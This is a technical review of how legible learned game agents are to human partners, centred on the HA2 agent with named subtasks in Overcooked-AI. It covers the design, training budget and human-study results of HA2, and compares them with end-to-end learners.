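# Do Named Strategies Make Learned Agents Easier for People to Coordinate With, and What Do They Cost?

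## What legibility means and how it is tested with human partners

In research on people who work with machines, legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can tell from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to do. An agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Legibility matters most when teammates cannot talk and must guess each other's plans. Much of the evidence on it comes from small cooperative games in which a person and an agent play for a shared score.

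In one such game, a person and an agent make onion soup in a small kitchen. The agent, holding an onion, may carry it around to the pot or leave it on the middle counter for the person, who is nearer the pot, to pick up. Both choices are sensible, and the person has about a second to guess which one the agent will make. If the person waits at the counter and the agent walks to the pot, the person has wasted time. If the person goes to fetch another onion and the agent leaves its onion on the counter, that onion may stay there until the game ends.

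An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into actions. Programmers can write a policy by hand, but most agents in this literature learn theirs through reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives points when they work, and training makes the actions that led to points more likely. The agent needs a partner to practise with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself, an approach called self-play.

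Many of these agents are end-to-end learners. A single network maps the observed kitchen directly to basic moves such as "left" or "interact", and no one can tell from any step in that process where the onion is going. Other agents first choose an option from a short list, such as "put the onion in the pot" or "put the onion on the counter", and then carry it out. Each option is a named strategy, meaning that it has a short label people understand. A named strategy is called a subtask if it lasts a few seconds and a convention if it lasts a whole game. A convention is a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. For example, placing an onion on the middle counter can mean that it is for the other player to take.

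The hardest version of the kitchen problem is zero-shot coordination, in which the agent works with a partner it never trained with and the two get no practice together. Regular partners can learn each other's habits, however odd, but strangers have to rely on what they can see, read or hear from each other.

### Showing, explaining and announcing

People use "legible" for at least three things, and an agent can have one without the others. First, its behaviour may reveal its goal, as when it turns towards the pot early and its partner sees where the onion is going. Second, a person may be able to follow its rules by hand and work out what it will do. The usual example of such a readable policy is a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. Third, the partner may get a status explanation, a short message such as "taking the onion to the pot", with no reason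 or next step.

An agent's policy can be separated from what its human partner is shown of it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house in Minecraft with an agent whose policy was made of decision trees only two questions deep. The policy was always the same, but some displays showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted, others showed only the short phrase at the end of that branch, and others showed neither. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) goes further by letting players change their teammate's tree after a game.

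A tree or a message doesn't change how the agent moves, and a player too busy to read the screen still has to rely on watching the agent. It therefore seems best to use "legibility" on its own only for behaviour and to have separate terms for trees and messages.

### Reading a goal from a movement

The standard definitions come from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that engineers had tended to conflate. Motion is predictable if it matches how an observer who already knows the goal expects the robot to reach it. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out from the motion so far.

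Legibility and predictability often go together, but they can differ when several goals are close to each other. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles standing side by side. An observer who knew the target would expect a straight reach, but for most of its length that reach could end at either bottle. An arm that swings wide, away from the wrong bottle, reveals its target early but looks slightly odd. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with how people write a diary in their habitual scrawl, which is predictable, but write more carefully when somebody else must read the note.

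Their formula for legibility starts from a model of the observer. The observer expects the robot to be efficient, and finds a goal less likely the more of a detour the path so far would be on the way to it. With a prior probability P(G) for each goal G, Bayes' rule gives

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−detour for G)

where the detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way on from here to G, minus the cheapest way to G from the start. The legibility of a whole movement is then the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*, with more weight on early moments:

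legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the movement, so a correct guess gets the most weight at the start and none at the end.

Suppose the kitchen floor has square tiles and distance is counted in steps. The pot is three steps ahead of the agent and one to the left, and the counter is three ahead and one to the right, so each is four steps away. The person initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The agent is going to the pot. If it walks straight ahead for three steps and then turns left, it stays equally far from both goals until the last step, so the probability of the pot stays at 0.5 until then. If it steps left first, the pot is three steps away and the counter is five. The detour for the pot is 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, and the detour for the counter is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the probability of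 the pot rises to 1 ÷ 1.135, or about 0.88, and stays there as the agent walks straight ahead to the pot.

The score is a weighted average of the values at the start and after each of the first three steps, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. The late turn scores 0.50, and the early turn scores (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.88) ÷ 10 = 0.73. Both routes take four steps, so the clearer one is no longer than the other, whereas the robot arm that swings wide has to leave its most efficient path.

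Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people read movement the way the formula predicts. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot and a human reaching for one of two targets. Some watched until they felt sure of the goal, then stopped the video and named it. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was real but small, with the type of movement accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. Other participants rated how well the movement matched their expectations. The straight reach scored higher for the dot and the human, as the theory predicts, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, they got five different answers, one of which was that its hand was too big to go straight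 in without knocking something over. What counts as predictable depends on what a person believes about the machine. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that exaggerating the movement beyond a certain point makes it less legible, because viewers start to wonder whether the robot has a goal at all.

A simpler test is to cut the video short and ask viewers to guess. The share who guess correctly is the legibility of that stretch of movement, with no formula needed. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, used this human baseline to compare ten scoring formulas, including Dragan's, and found that people's guesses also depended on their viewing angle. In both kinds of test the observer only watches, whereas a cook with a pot about to finish also has to act.

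### Two games for people and agents

Most of the kitchen studies use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, and the team gets 20 points per soup. Each cook has six actions: moving in four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. There are five layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in Coordination Ring, they have to circulate without blocking the way. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a different job that is quicker from their side. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the layout of the opening scene, each cook can carry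 onions the long way round, but passing them over the counter is faster.

Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents scored very well with themselves and far worse with a model of human play. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker. This happens because a self-play agent has trained only with partners who act as it would. In one case, the person is closer to the onions and the agent is better placed to serve, so the efficient plan is for the person to fetch an onion. The person heads for a plate instead, but the agent keeps heading for a plate too, as if the person were following the efficient plan.

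Two common remedies change the agent's training partner. Behavioural cloning play (BCP) first trains a model to imitate recorded human games, then trains the agent with that model as its partner. Carroll and colleagues used this approach, and their agent did better with people than the self-play agents on most layouts. Fictitious co-play (FCP) needs no human recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately and kept three snapshots of each: untrained, half-trained and finished. They then trained another agent to play as well as possible with all of these partners, which differed in habits and skill. Including the untrained and half-trained partners, rather than only the finished ones, raised the average number of soups the team delivered with a simulated human from 4.7 to 10.6 per game. In a study with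 114 people, FCP agents scored higher than both self-play and BCP agents, and people preferred them as partners.

FCP and BCP agents learn end to end and have no named strategies, so they are the baselines for judging whether named strategies are worth having. Self-play agents are too weak a baseline for this.

Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, tests communication rather than movement. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses one of eight shared tokens; a discard restores a token. Three misplayed cards end the game with a score of zero.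 Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players everything about their cards, so good players also infer meaning from the choice of hint. If a teammate points to a single red card when there was no other reason to mention it, the card is probably playable. Agents that train together also invent such conventions, but Carroll and colleagues describe some that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

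### What each measure leaves out

Nearly every study reports the team score, but this measure doesn't separate the partners' contributions. A person who cooks quickly can get a respectable score even if their partner stands in a corner.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) set out to measure interdependence between players, which the score does not show. They describe every move by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Two moves are interdependent when one player's move creates the condition that the other player's move needs, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The exchange is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup rather than just going back and forth between the cooks. The researchers then had people play on two of the layouts with four agents built for zero-shot coordination, including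 an FCP agent.

The correlation between score and the number of constructive exchanges was 0.81 on Forced Coordination but only 0.19 on Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. COLE, the highest-scoring agent on Counter Circuit, averaged 76 points there with fewer than two constructive exchanges, compared with 57 points and more than eleven exchanges on Forced Coordination. People still tried to cooperate on Counter Circuit, but the four agents ignored between 70% and 98% of the exchanges their human partners started. The FCP agent ignored the largest share, although players in Strouse's study five years earlier had preferred agents trained with its method.

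The correlation on Forced Coordination is nearly guaranteed, because no soup gets served there unless the cooks pass things to each other. The measure also counts an onion on the counter as an offer whether or not the person meant it as one, and two cooks who never pass anything may still be coordinating well. But the finding shows that, where cooperation is optional, a high score is poor evidence of it. It also seems that agents could learn to cooperate more. In a preliminary experiment, a bonus for constructive exchanges during training made them more frequent and left the task score about the same.

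Researchers can test what a person understands about an agent by stopping the game and asking. In this method, which comes from research on situation awareness, they blank the screen and ask factual questions at three levels: what is happening now, how the agent is making its decisions, and what it will do next. Paleja and colleagues asked 48 people three questions per level every two minutes. The answers measure prediction more directly than any score does, but the interruptions can distract people and make them play worse. Paleja and colleagues therefore put the questions to people watching recorded play and left them out of their study of team performance. So the evidence that a display helps people predict came from a different experiment than the evidence that it helps a team perform.

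A prediction test includes only the last kind of question, and some researchers run it without human participants. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a neural network to predict an agent's next five moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For MuZero, an agent that searches through imagined futures before each move, the network got all five right 40% of the time from the current position and move alone, and 87% of the time when it also had the agent's plan. For agents without an explicit plan, access to their inner workings helped much less. These results give some support to the idea of having agents make their choices explicit. However, the network was trained on 50,000 recorded moves and had no task of its own to do while predicting, and MuZero's plan is a sequence of imagined moves rather than a named strategy.

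Finally, people can rate how far they agree with statements about trust or about fluency, meaning how smoothly the teamwork went. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-point scale for how cooperative a partner seems, with items such as whether the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". In one of the paper's studies, 94 students played Hanabi and gave average ratings of 4.1 to a human partner, 3.7 to a rule-based agent derived from human play, and 2.4 to a reinforcement-learning agent.

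The students may have rated the learning agent lower because they could not follow it, or because it played badly, and a questionnaire cannot easily separate the two. Legibility could explain the ratings, since the rule-based agent plays by strategies that people recognise. But the learning agent had practised only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with anyone else. Ratings on the scale were also closely correlated with ratings of competence.

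### From a name to a higher score

The argument for named strategies has three steps. An agent that picks from named options is easier for its partner to predict, a person who can predict the agent acts better, and the team scores more as a result. Each step is plausible, but a study that compares only final scores does not test any of them separately.

The closest support for the whole chain comes from research on robot movement. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task shared with a person and raised ratings of trust and comfort. However, a strategy's label differs from a robot's movement, and each link in the chain can fail even when the others hold.

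Accurate strategy names do not help a partner predict an agent's actions if the partner never sees them, or if the agent switches strategies so often that knowing the current one is little help. Testing whether names improve prediction requires asking real people what an agent will do next, and comparing two agents that differ as little as possible apart from the names.

People who can predict a machine do not necessarily respond well to it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed shapes in coloured holes. They varied how clearly the arm's movements showed where it was heading and how often it was heading for the right hole. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people tended to withhold needed corrections from the robot that was often wrong and make unnecessary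 ones to the robot that was usually right. The robot's track record influenced what people did beyond what its movements revealed.

Better-informed people may not score higher, either. In the Minecraft study, novices gained from some of the explanations, but experts built more slowly with them than without. Paleja and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the attention the explanations took up.

A team can also score higher without the person getting better at predicting the agent. Carroll and colleagues attributed the advantage of their human-trained agent to its adapting to the person, which didn't require the person to predict it. Such adaptation may also explain the success of any other agent that does well with people, including HA2, in which a manager picks a named subtask and a worker carries it out. If teams with HA2 score higher, the names may have helped the person understand the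 agent, or they may only have helped the agent learn.

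## How an agent learns to choose among named subtasks

HA2 stands for Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents, where "ad hoc" refers to teaming up with a stranger. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) built it on hierarchical reinforcement learning, an older idea in which one part of the agent decides what to do next and another part works out the moves (*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*).

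In the usual formulation, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), the agent picks from a set of options, which are courses of action that can last many steps. Each option has three parts: the situations in which it can start, the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and a rule for when it stops. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option and, when that option stops, picks another.

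People understand an option such as opening a door because people wrote it. An agent can also learn its own intermediate goals, which need not mean anything to people. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) splits an agent into a manager and a worker. The manager's goal is a direction in a space of numbers that the manager learns, and the worker earns reward for moving the agent's situation in that direction over the next ten steps. When the researchers plotted the goals from the first room of one Atari game, some matched useful waypoints. But nothing in the training required this, and a teammate could not have read the goals during play.

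HA2 keeps this design's manager and worker but replaces the learned directions with a fixed list of subtasks that people wrote.

### The list of subtasks

A player in Overcooked-AI picks things up and puts them down only by pressing "interact", so every subtask can end with one press. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues listed every possible result of a press, which gave them eleven named subtasks, and added a twelfth called "unknown". What the agent is holding determines which of the eleven it can do.

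| The agent is holding | Subtasks open to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up an onion from the dispenser; pick up an onion from a counter; pick up a dish from the dispenser; pick up a dish from a counter; pick up a soup from a counter |
| An onion | Put the onion in a pot; put the onion on a counter |
| An empty dish | Get soup from a pot; put the dish on a counter |
| A soup | Serve the soup; put the soup on a counter |

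The published list includes "get soup from pot" twice, so the table uses the corrected list from *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), which reused the agent.

A partner can narrow down the list of subtasks without being told anything. If the partner sees the agent holding an onion, only two named subtasks remain. From the label, the partner would learn only whether the onion is going in a pot or on a counter, not exactly where, since "put the onion in a pot" covers every pot with room in it.

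### Training the worker

The worker learns to carry out whichever subtask the manager picks. Its input is the observed kitchen plus an extra layer that marks every tile where the current subtask can end. For "put the onion in a pot", the layer marks each pot that isn't full. The worker receives the subtask as these marked tiles rather than as the English phrase, which is only for people.

For this training, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues changed the game so that each round consists of a single subtask. The round ends when the worker presses "interact" or runs out of time. The worker earns +1 for completing the right subtask and −1 otherwise. The next subtask is chosen from those possible at that point, and those that have come up less often are more likely to be chosen, so the worker practices all of them. The researchers left out "unknown" because it has no outcome to complete.

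The worker can also earn small bonuses. When it picks something up from a counter or puts something down on one, the bonus grows with the number of steps that using that counter saves compared with walking. When it puts an onion in a pot, it earns more for choosing the pot that already holds more onions. In Counter Circuit, where passing over the middle counter is faster than walking round, the counter bonus guides the worker toward passing well. An end-to-end learner has to discover how to do this from the soup score, so if HA2 does better there, the bonus may be part of the reason.

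HA2's worker gets no reward for the team's soups. Dayan and Hinton's original proposal for feudal learning hid the game's reward from the lower level completely. Vezhnevets and colleagues later gave their worker a mixture of the manager's reward and the game's reward, but HA2 returns to the stricter separation. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues expected this to prevent habits that work only with the training partner. An agent that controls its own moves and earns points for the team's soups may learn, for example, to hold on to its onion until its training partner stands on a certain tile facing a certain way. HA2's worker gets no reward for what the partner does, and its manager doesn't control individual moves, so neither should find it easy to learn such a habit.

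### Training the manager

The manager observes the kitchen and gives each of the twelve subtasks a probability. A mask removes the subtasks that are impossible at that moment, such as putting an onion in the pot with empty hands. The manager's only reward is the game's 20 points per soup, so it has to learn from the soup count when each subtask is worth doing.

The agent learns to choose among subtasks by playing with a partner. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained two versions of HA2 with different partners. One practised with a model of human play, as a BCP agent does, and the other with a population of self-play agents, as an FCP agent does. Each version can be compared with an end-to-end learner that had the same kind of practice.

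In the notation that Fernandes and Sardinha use, o is the observation, z is a subtask and a is a basic move. The manager is π_H(z | o), the probability of picking subtask z given observation o. The worker is π_W(a | o, z), the probability of making move a given the observation and the subtask. During play, HA2 repeats this procedure:

```
at every timestep:
    o       = what the agent observes now
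    allowed = the subtasks that are possible in o
    z       = a subtask drawn from π_H(z | o), restricted to allowed
    layer   = map of the places where z can end (empty if z is "unknown")
    a       = a move drawn from π_W(a | o, z), with z given as the layer
    make move a
```

The networks have no memory. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried versions that had one, and these scored lower.

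The following eight timesteps are an illustration with invented probabilities. The agent is in the lower corridor of Counter Circuit, facing the onion dispenser, with the middle counter behind it. The person is in the upper corridor, on the same side as the pots, but too far away to take anything from the counter. After step 3 the person walks up to the counter, and at step 7 they pick up the onion the agent left there. The table omits "unknown", which the manager could also pick.

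| Step | Holding | Manager's probabilities after masking | Subtask picked | Worker's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Onion from dispenser 0.80, dish from dispenser 0.20 | Onion from dispenser | Interact |
| 2 | Onion | Pot 0.60, counter 0.40 | Put onion in pot | Left |
| 3 | Onion | Pot 0.55, counter 0.45 | Put onion in pot | Left |
| 4 | Onion | Pot 0.30, counter 0.70 | Put onion on counter | Right |
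| 5 | Onion | Pot 0.20, counter 0.80 | Put onion on counter | Up (turns to face the counter) |
| 6 | Onion | Pot 0.10, counter 0.90 | Put onion on counter | Interact |
| 7 | Nothing | Onion from dispenser 0.70, dish from dispenser 0.25, onion from counter 0.05 | Onion from dispenser | Right |
| 8 | Nothing | Onion from dispenser 0.75, dish from dispenser 0.25 | Onion from dispenser | Down (turns to face the dispenser) |

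The agent could take back its own onion at step 7 but not at step 8, because by then the person has it and the mask has removed that subtask. The game in the HA2 experiments ran at five timesteps per second, so the whole sequence takes 1.6 seconds.

### A label that lasts one timestep

At step 4 the agent turns round because its manager has picked a different subtask. For two steps the subtask had been "put the onion in the pot", and a partner who knew this would have expected the onion to arrive there. Then the person moved and the subtask probabilities changed. HA2 allows this switch because the manager chooses again at every timestep, whether or not the last subtask is finished.

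*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teaming* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the agent with twelve separately trained workers, one per subtask. The worker the manager picked stayed in control until the next "interact". In the pseudocode, that means drawing a new z only if the last move was "interact". With this rule, the agent in the illustration would have carried its onion round the end of the counter and put it in the pot at step 9, provided nobody was in the way.

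An option also normally keeps control once it is selected. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), for instance, it does so until its own stopping condition is met. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that "an option is not just a label", since it also specifies where it can begin, how it acts and when it stops. In HA2, the mask determines where a subtask can begin, and the worker determines how to carry it out. Subtasks also have an end during the worker's training, but in play each lasts one timestep unless the manager picks it again.

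Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues made the change because, with their computing budget, choosing at every timestep improved both final performance and the amount learned per step of play. They give no figures for the gain. A likely reason is that the manager has more choices to learn from. If a subtask takes ten timesteps on average, choosing at every timestep gives the manager ten times as many choices in the same amount of play.

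There is also an older theoretical case for letting an agent change its mind. Sutton and colleagues compare two quantities while an option is running. Q(s, o) is the reward the agent can expect from situation s if it continues with its current option, here written o, until it stops. V(s) is what it can expect if it chooses afresh. They propose a simple rule:

interrupt the current option whenever V(s) > Q(s, o)

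Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent following this rule never does worse in expectation than one that always finishes what it started, and does better if it ever interrupts. In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space by heading for one landmark after another. It needs 600 steps if it must reach each landmark and 474 if it may turn toward the next one early. The best possible route takes 425. They point out that options are useful even if the agent follows each one for only a single step before reconsidering, because options can make it much quicker to work out which situations are valuable.

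The proof applies to environments where what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. A human partner doesn't fit that description well. Someone who has watched the agent set off for the pot may already have gone to fetch a dish, so the value of switching subtasks now depends on what the agent's earlier movements led that person to expect. The agent could in principle learn to account for this, but only if its training partners form expectations as people do.

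How long a label lasts depends on the probability the manager assigns to it. If the manager gives the current subtask a probability of 0.9 at each timestep and draws afresh every time, the chance that the same subtask survives the next five draws is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At 0.99 per timestep, it would be about 0.95. In a pilot test with eight graduate students, Fernandes and Sardinha displayed the manager's selection continuously, and it changed frequently even while the agent was steadily carrying out a task. They had trained this manager by self-play on Counter Circuit and combined it with the original workers, so the original manager may switch more or less often. They interpret a selection as the agent's intention at that moment rather than a commitment, which became a problem when they announced the selections to players.

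The missing commitment also affects what the names can do for a partner who never sees them. Because HA2 draws a new subtask each time, its two parts can be combined into one ordinary policy:

π(a | o) = Σ_z π_H(z | o) × π_W(a | o, z)

At step 2 of the illustration, the worker would go left for the pot and up for the counter. If it always makes those moves, the agent as a whole goes left with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. An end-to-end learner with the same probabilities would behave identically, so an observer could not tell which agent used subtasks. Any difference a partner notices must therefore come from what the two agents learned, which the subtasks can strongly influence. When an agent keeps its subtask until it is finished, the equation no longer applies. As Sutton and colleagues note, its next move then depends on both the current situation and the option it is following.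 A partner who has guessed the subtask from the first few moves can rely on that guess until the next "interact".

Vezhnevets and colleagues note that agents that learn their options and how to choose between them at the same time tend to end up either using one option for everything or switching options at every step. Researchers usually add a penalty or constraint to prevent this. HA2 can switch constantly and still work because people defined each subtask beforehand and the worker was trained separately to carry it out. A subtask such as "put the onion in the pot" therefore keeps its meaning even when it applies for only a fifth of a second.

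### What stays opaque and what people build by hand

HA2 makes one step of its decision readable. Anyone with access to the agent can look up which subtask it has picked and how close the alternatives were, such as 0.55 against 0.45 at step 3. But the manager that produced those numbers is a neural network, and the numbers don't explain why it preferred one subtask to another. The turn at step 4 looks like a response to the person's approach, but "because you came to the counter" would be a guess at the reason. Fernandes and Sardinha point out that the manager has no explicit model of its teammate. The person's position is part of the observation, just as a counter's position is. The worker is also a neural network, so its choice of route to the pot is unexplained too. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warn that this opacity could lead people to misplace their trust in the agent.

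People can adjust the agent's choices at the readable step. In slides for their 2025 conference presentation of HA2, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report raising or lowering the weight of certain subtasks by hand after training. The average score rose from 104 to 108 with human partners and from 137 to 154 when the agent played with a copy of itself. An end-to-end learner has no comparable setting, because no single output corresponds to a subtask such as fetching dishes.

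This structure requires people who know the game to write the list of subtasks, along with code that recognises which one a player has just completed, which ones are possible and where each can end. They also have to build two altered versions of the game, one for the worker, with its own rewards and starting positions, and one for the manager, with the twelve subtasks in place of the six basic moves. The code that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues published for the 2023 agent has separate files for the subtasks and for each altered game. The counter and pot bonuses also depend on somebody's judgement about good play.

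Overcooked-AI is also convenient because every subtask ends with a press of the "interact" button. In a task without a clear marker, such as two people carrying a table through a doorway, the designers would have to decide where one subtask ends and the next begins. Some divisions might make learning easier for the agent but match less closely how people divide the task.

### The training budget

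Every agent in the comparison trained for 48 hours on one V100 graphics processor. For HA2, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues split that time equally between the worker and the manager.

| Agent | Hours | Timesteps of play |
|---|---|---|
| BCP | 48 | About 119 million |
| FCP | 48 | About 119 million |
| HA2, worker | 24 | About 31 million |
| HA2, manager | 24 | About 35 million |
| HA2, total | 48 | About 66 million |

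HA2 completes fewer timesteps per hour because each one requires two predictions, one from the manager and one from the worker. It therefore had a little over half as much play to learn from as the end-to-end learners. More time would probably have changed little, since all the agents reached over 98% of their best performance in the first half of their training. The 48 hours do not include the time people spent writing subtasks and altering the game.

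Equal computing time makes the comparison between HA2 and these baselines fair, but the FCP baseline is smaller than the original. Strouse and colleagues trained their agent with 96 partners for a billion timesteps. The FCP agent here trained with 24 partners, drawn from eight self-play agents, for about an eighth as many timesteps. The FCP-trained version of HA2 practised with the same 24 partners, so a higher score for HA2 would show an advantage at this scale, but not necessarily against a full-sized FCP agent.

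## What happened when people played with the named-subtask agent

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared HA2-BCP with BCP, and HA2-FCP with FCP. In each comparison, the HA2 agent and the end-to-end learner had trained with the same partners.

### The study with people

The researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play with HA2-BCP and BCP, and 25 more to play with HA2-FCP and FCP. After exclusions, 47 and 24 remained. Everyone first had to serve a soup in a short tutorial. They then played ten 80-second rounds, one with each of their two agents on each of the five layouts, in random order. On each layout they controlled the same cook both times, so the two agents had the same job. Because everyone played with both agents, a skilled player raised the scores of both. The researchers dropped a pair of rounds if the person completed fewer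 than five subtasks in either round.

In both comparisons, teams scored over 18.3% more with HA2 than with the end-to-end learner. HA2-FCP averaged 165 points with people, so FCP averaged no more than about 139. That is a gap of at least 25 points, or a little over one extra soup per round.

In both comparisons, HA2's lead was statistically significant on Asymmetric Advantages, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, but not on Cramped Room or Coordination Ring. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had expected smaller differences on those two layouts because the end-to-end learners' scores there were already closer to the best score two people had reached together.

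After each pair of rounds, participants chose the agent they preferred. They picked HA2-BCP over BCP 57.68% of the time and HA2-FCP over FCP 65.25% of the time. Both results are statistically significant (p = 0.0070 and p = 0.0000018), but the tests treated each choice as independent even though each person made up to five. Participants had a small financial reason to prefer the agent that helped them serve more dishes, since they earned four cents per dish on top of a three-dollar base payment.

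After each round, participants also rated their agreement with eight statements on a seven-point scale. In both comparisons, people agreed significantly more with the statement ["I understood what the agent was trying to accomplish"] after playing with HA2, and they also found HA2 more intelligent and more cooperative. People trusted HA2-FCP more than FCP, found the teamwork with it more fluent, and felt more strongly that it had helped them adapt to the task.

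HA2 did not announce its subtasks in this study. Whatever people understood about it, they had learned from watching it move.

### The same agents without people

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also paired the agents with three artificial partners they had not encountered in training: a self-play agent, a model of human play, and an agent that acted at random. They trained each of the four agents five times from different random starting points. The scores below are averages over the five training runs and three partners, and the rounds were as long as those with people.

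| Layout | BCP | HA2-BCP | FCP | HA2-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 199.9 | 278.3 | 210.8 | 293.5 |
| Coordination Ring | 79.2 | 133.3 | 138.6 | 147.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 17.1 | 91.2 | 74.3 | 99.9 |
| Cramped Room | 143.1 | 177.7 | 183.9 | 185.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 73.1 | 77.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Average | 102.5 | 151.6 | 133.0 | 157.0 |

HA2 scored 47.9% higher than BCP and 18.0% higher than FCP on average. Most of the gain came from a few layouts. On Counter Circuit, BCP averaged less than one soup per round and HA2-BCP averaged more than four. On Cramped Room, FCP and HA2-FCP scored almost the same. HA2's scores also varied less across training runs, with a standard error of the average of 1.3 points for HA2-FCP and 8.8 for FCP.

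Forced Coordination was the only layout where the agents trained with a model of human play did better than those trained with the population. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that this is because a third of the population is untrained. Neither cook can serve a soup alone in this layout, so practice with an untrained partner earns no reward, and the agent loses about a third of its useful training.

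For a harder test, the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and gave the agents no further training. They had no other agents trained in the altered kitchens, so each agent played with a copy of itself.

| Altered layout | BCP | HA2-BCP | FCP | HA2-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 23.6 | 157.2 | 7.6 | 208.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 11.6 | 152.8 | 22.8 | 143.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.0 | 70.0 | 9.2 | 110.0 |
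| Cramped Room | 5.6 | 162.4 | 0.8 | 154.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 10.4 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 20.8 |
| Average | 10.6 | 111.9 | 8.7 | 127.3 |

The end-to-end learners' scores fell to about half a soup per round. FCP had averaged 184 points with unfamiliar partners on the original Cramped Room, but it scored almost nothing on the altered one when paired with a copy of itself. HA2 kept most of its score on every layout except Forced Coordination, where all four agents did badly.

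HA2's design may explain this, since the pot's mark on the worker's map moves whenever the pot does. The end-to-end learners also observe the pot's new position, but they had trained in only five kitchens and had apparently learned routes that worked only there. Dividing the game into subtasks therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on whether a partner understands the agent.

### Did people play better because they understood the agent?

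Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wanted HA2 to divide up the task the way people do. They predicted that it would be more focused on its task, and that people would therefore find it easier to understand and adapt to. People rated HA2 more understandable in both comparisons, and the researchers take the ratings as support for their prediction. In their 2023 study, 55 people also rated the earlier version of the agent more understandable than three end-to-end learners.

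But HA2's lead was about as large with artificial partners. The smaller of its two leads was 18.0% with them and at least 18.3% with people. One of the three artificial partners acts at random, so it cannot benefit from knowing where an onion is going. The other two respond to the state of the kitchen but were not built to infer a new teammate's intentions. If HA2 simply copes better with unfamiliar partners and situations, it should score higher with all three and with people. However, the published averages combine the three artificial partners, so they do not show how much HA2 gained with the random one.

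Other research suggests that coping with unfamiliar situations matters a great deal in this game. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents separately, then paired them with each other. On Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with copies of themselves but only 59 with one another. The researchers then changed the training. They repeatedly let ten agents play each other, saved every tenth situation that arose, and started later training games from those situations. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on conventions. Their average with one another rose to 140 on Counter Circuit, and from 138 to 193 on Forced Coordination.

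These agents had no subtasks. They had simply trained in a wider range of situations, and HA2's worker does too. Each of its practice rounds starts where the last one ended, and the worker practises every subtask, including many that efficient players seldom do, such as picking up a dish left on a counter.

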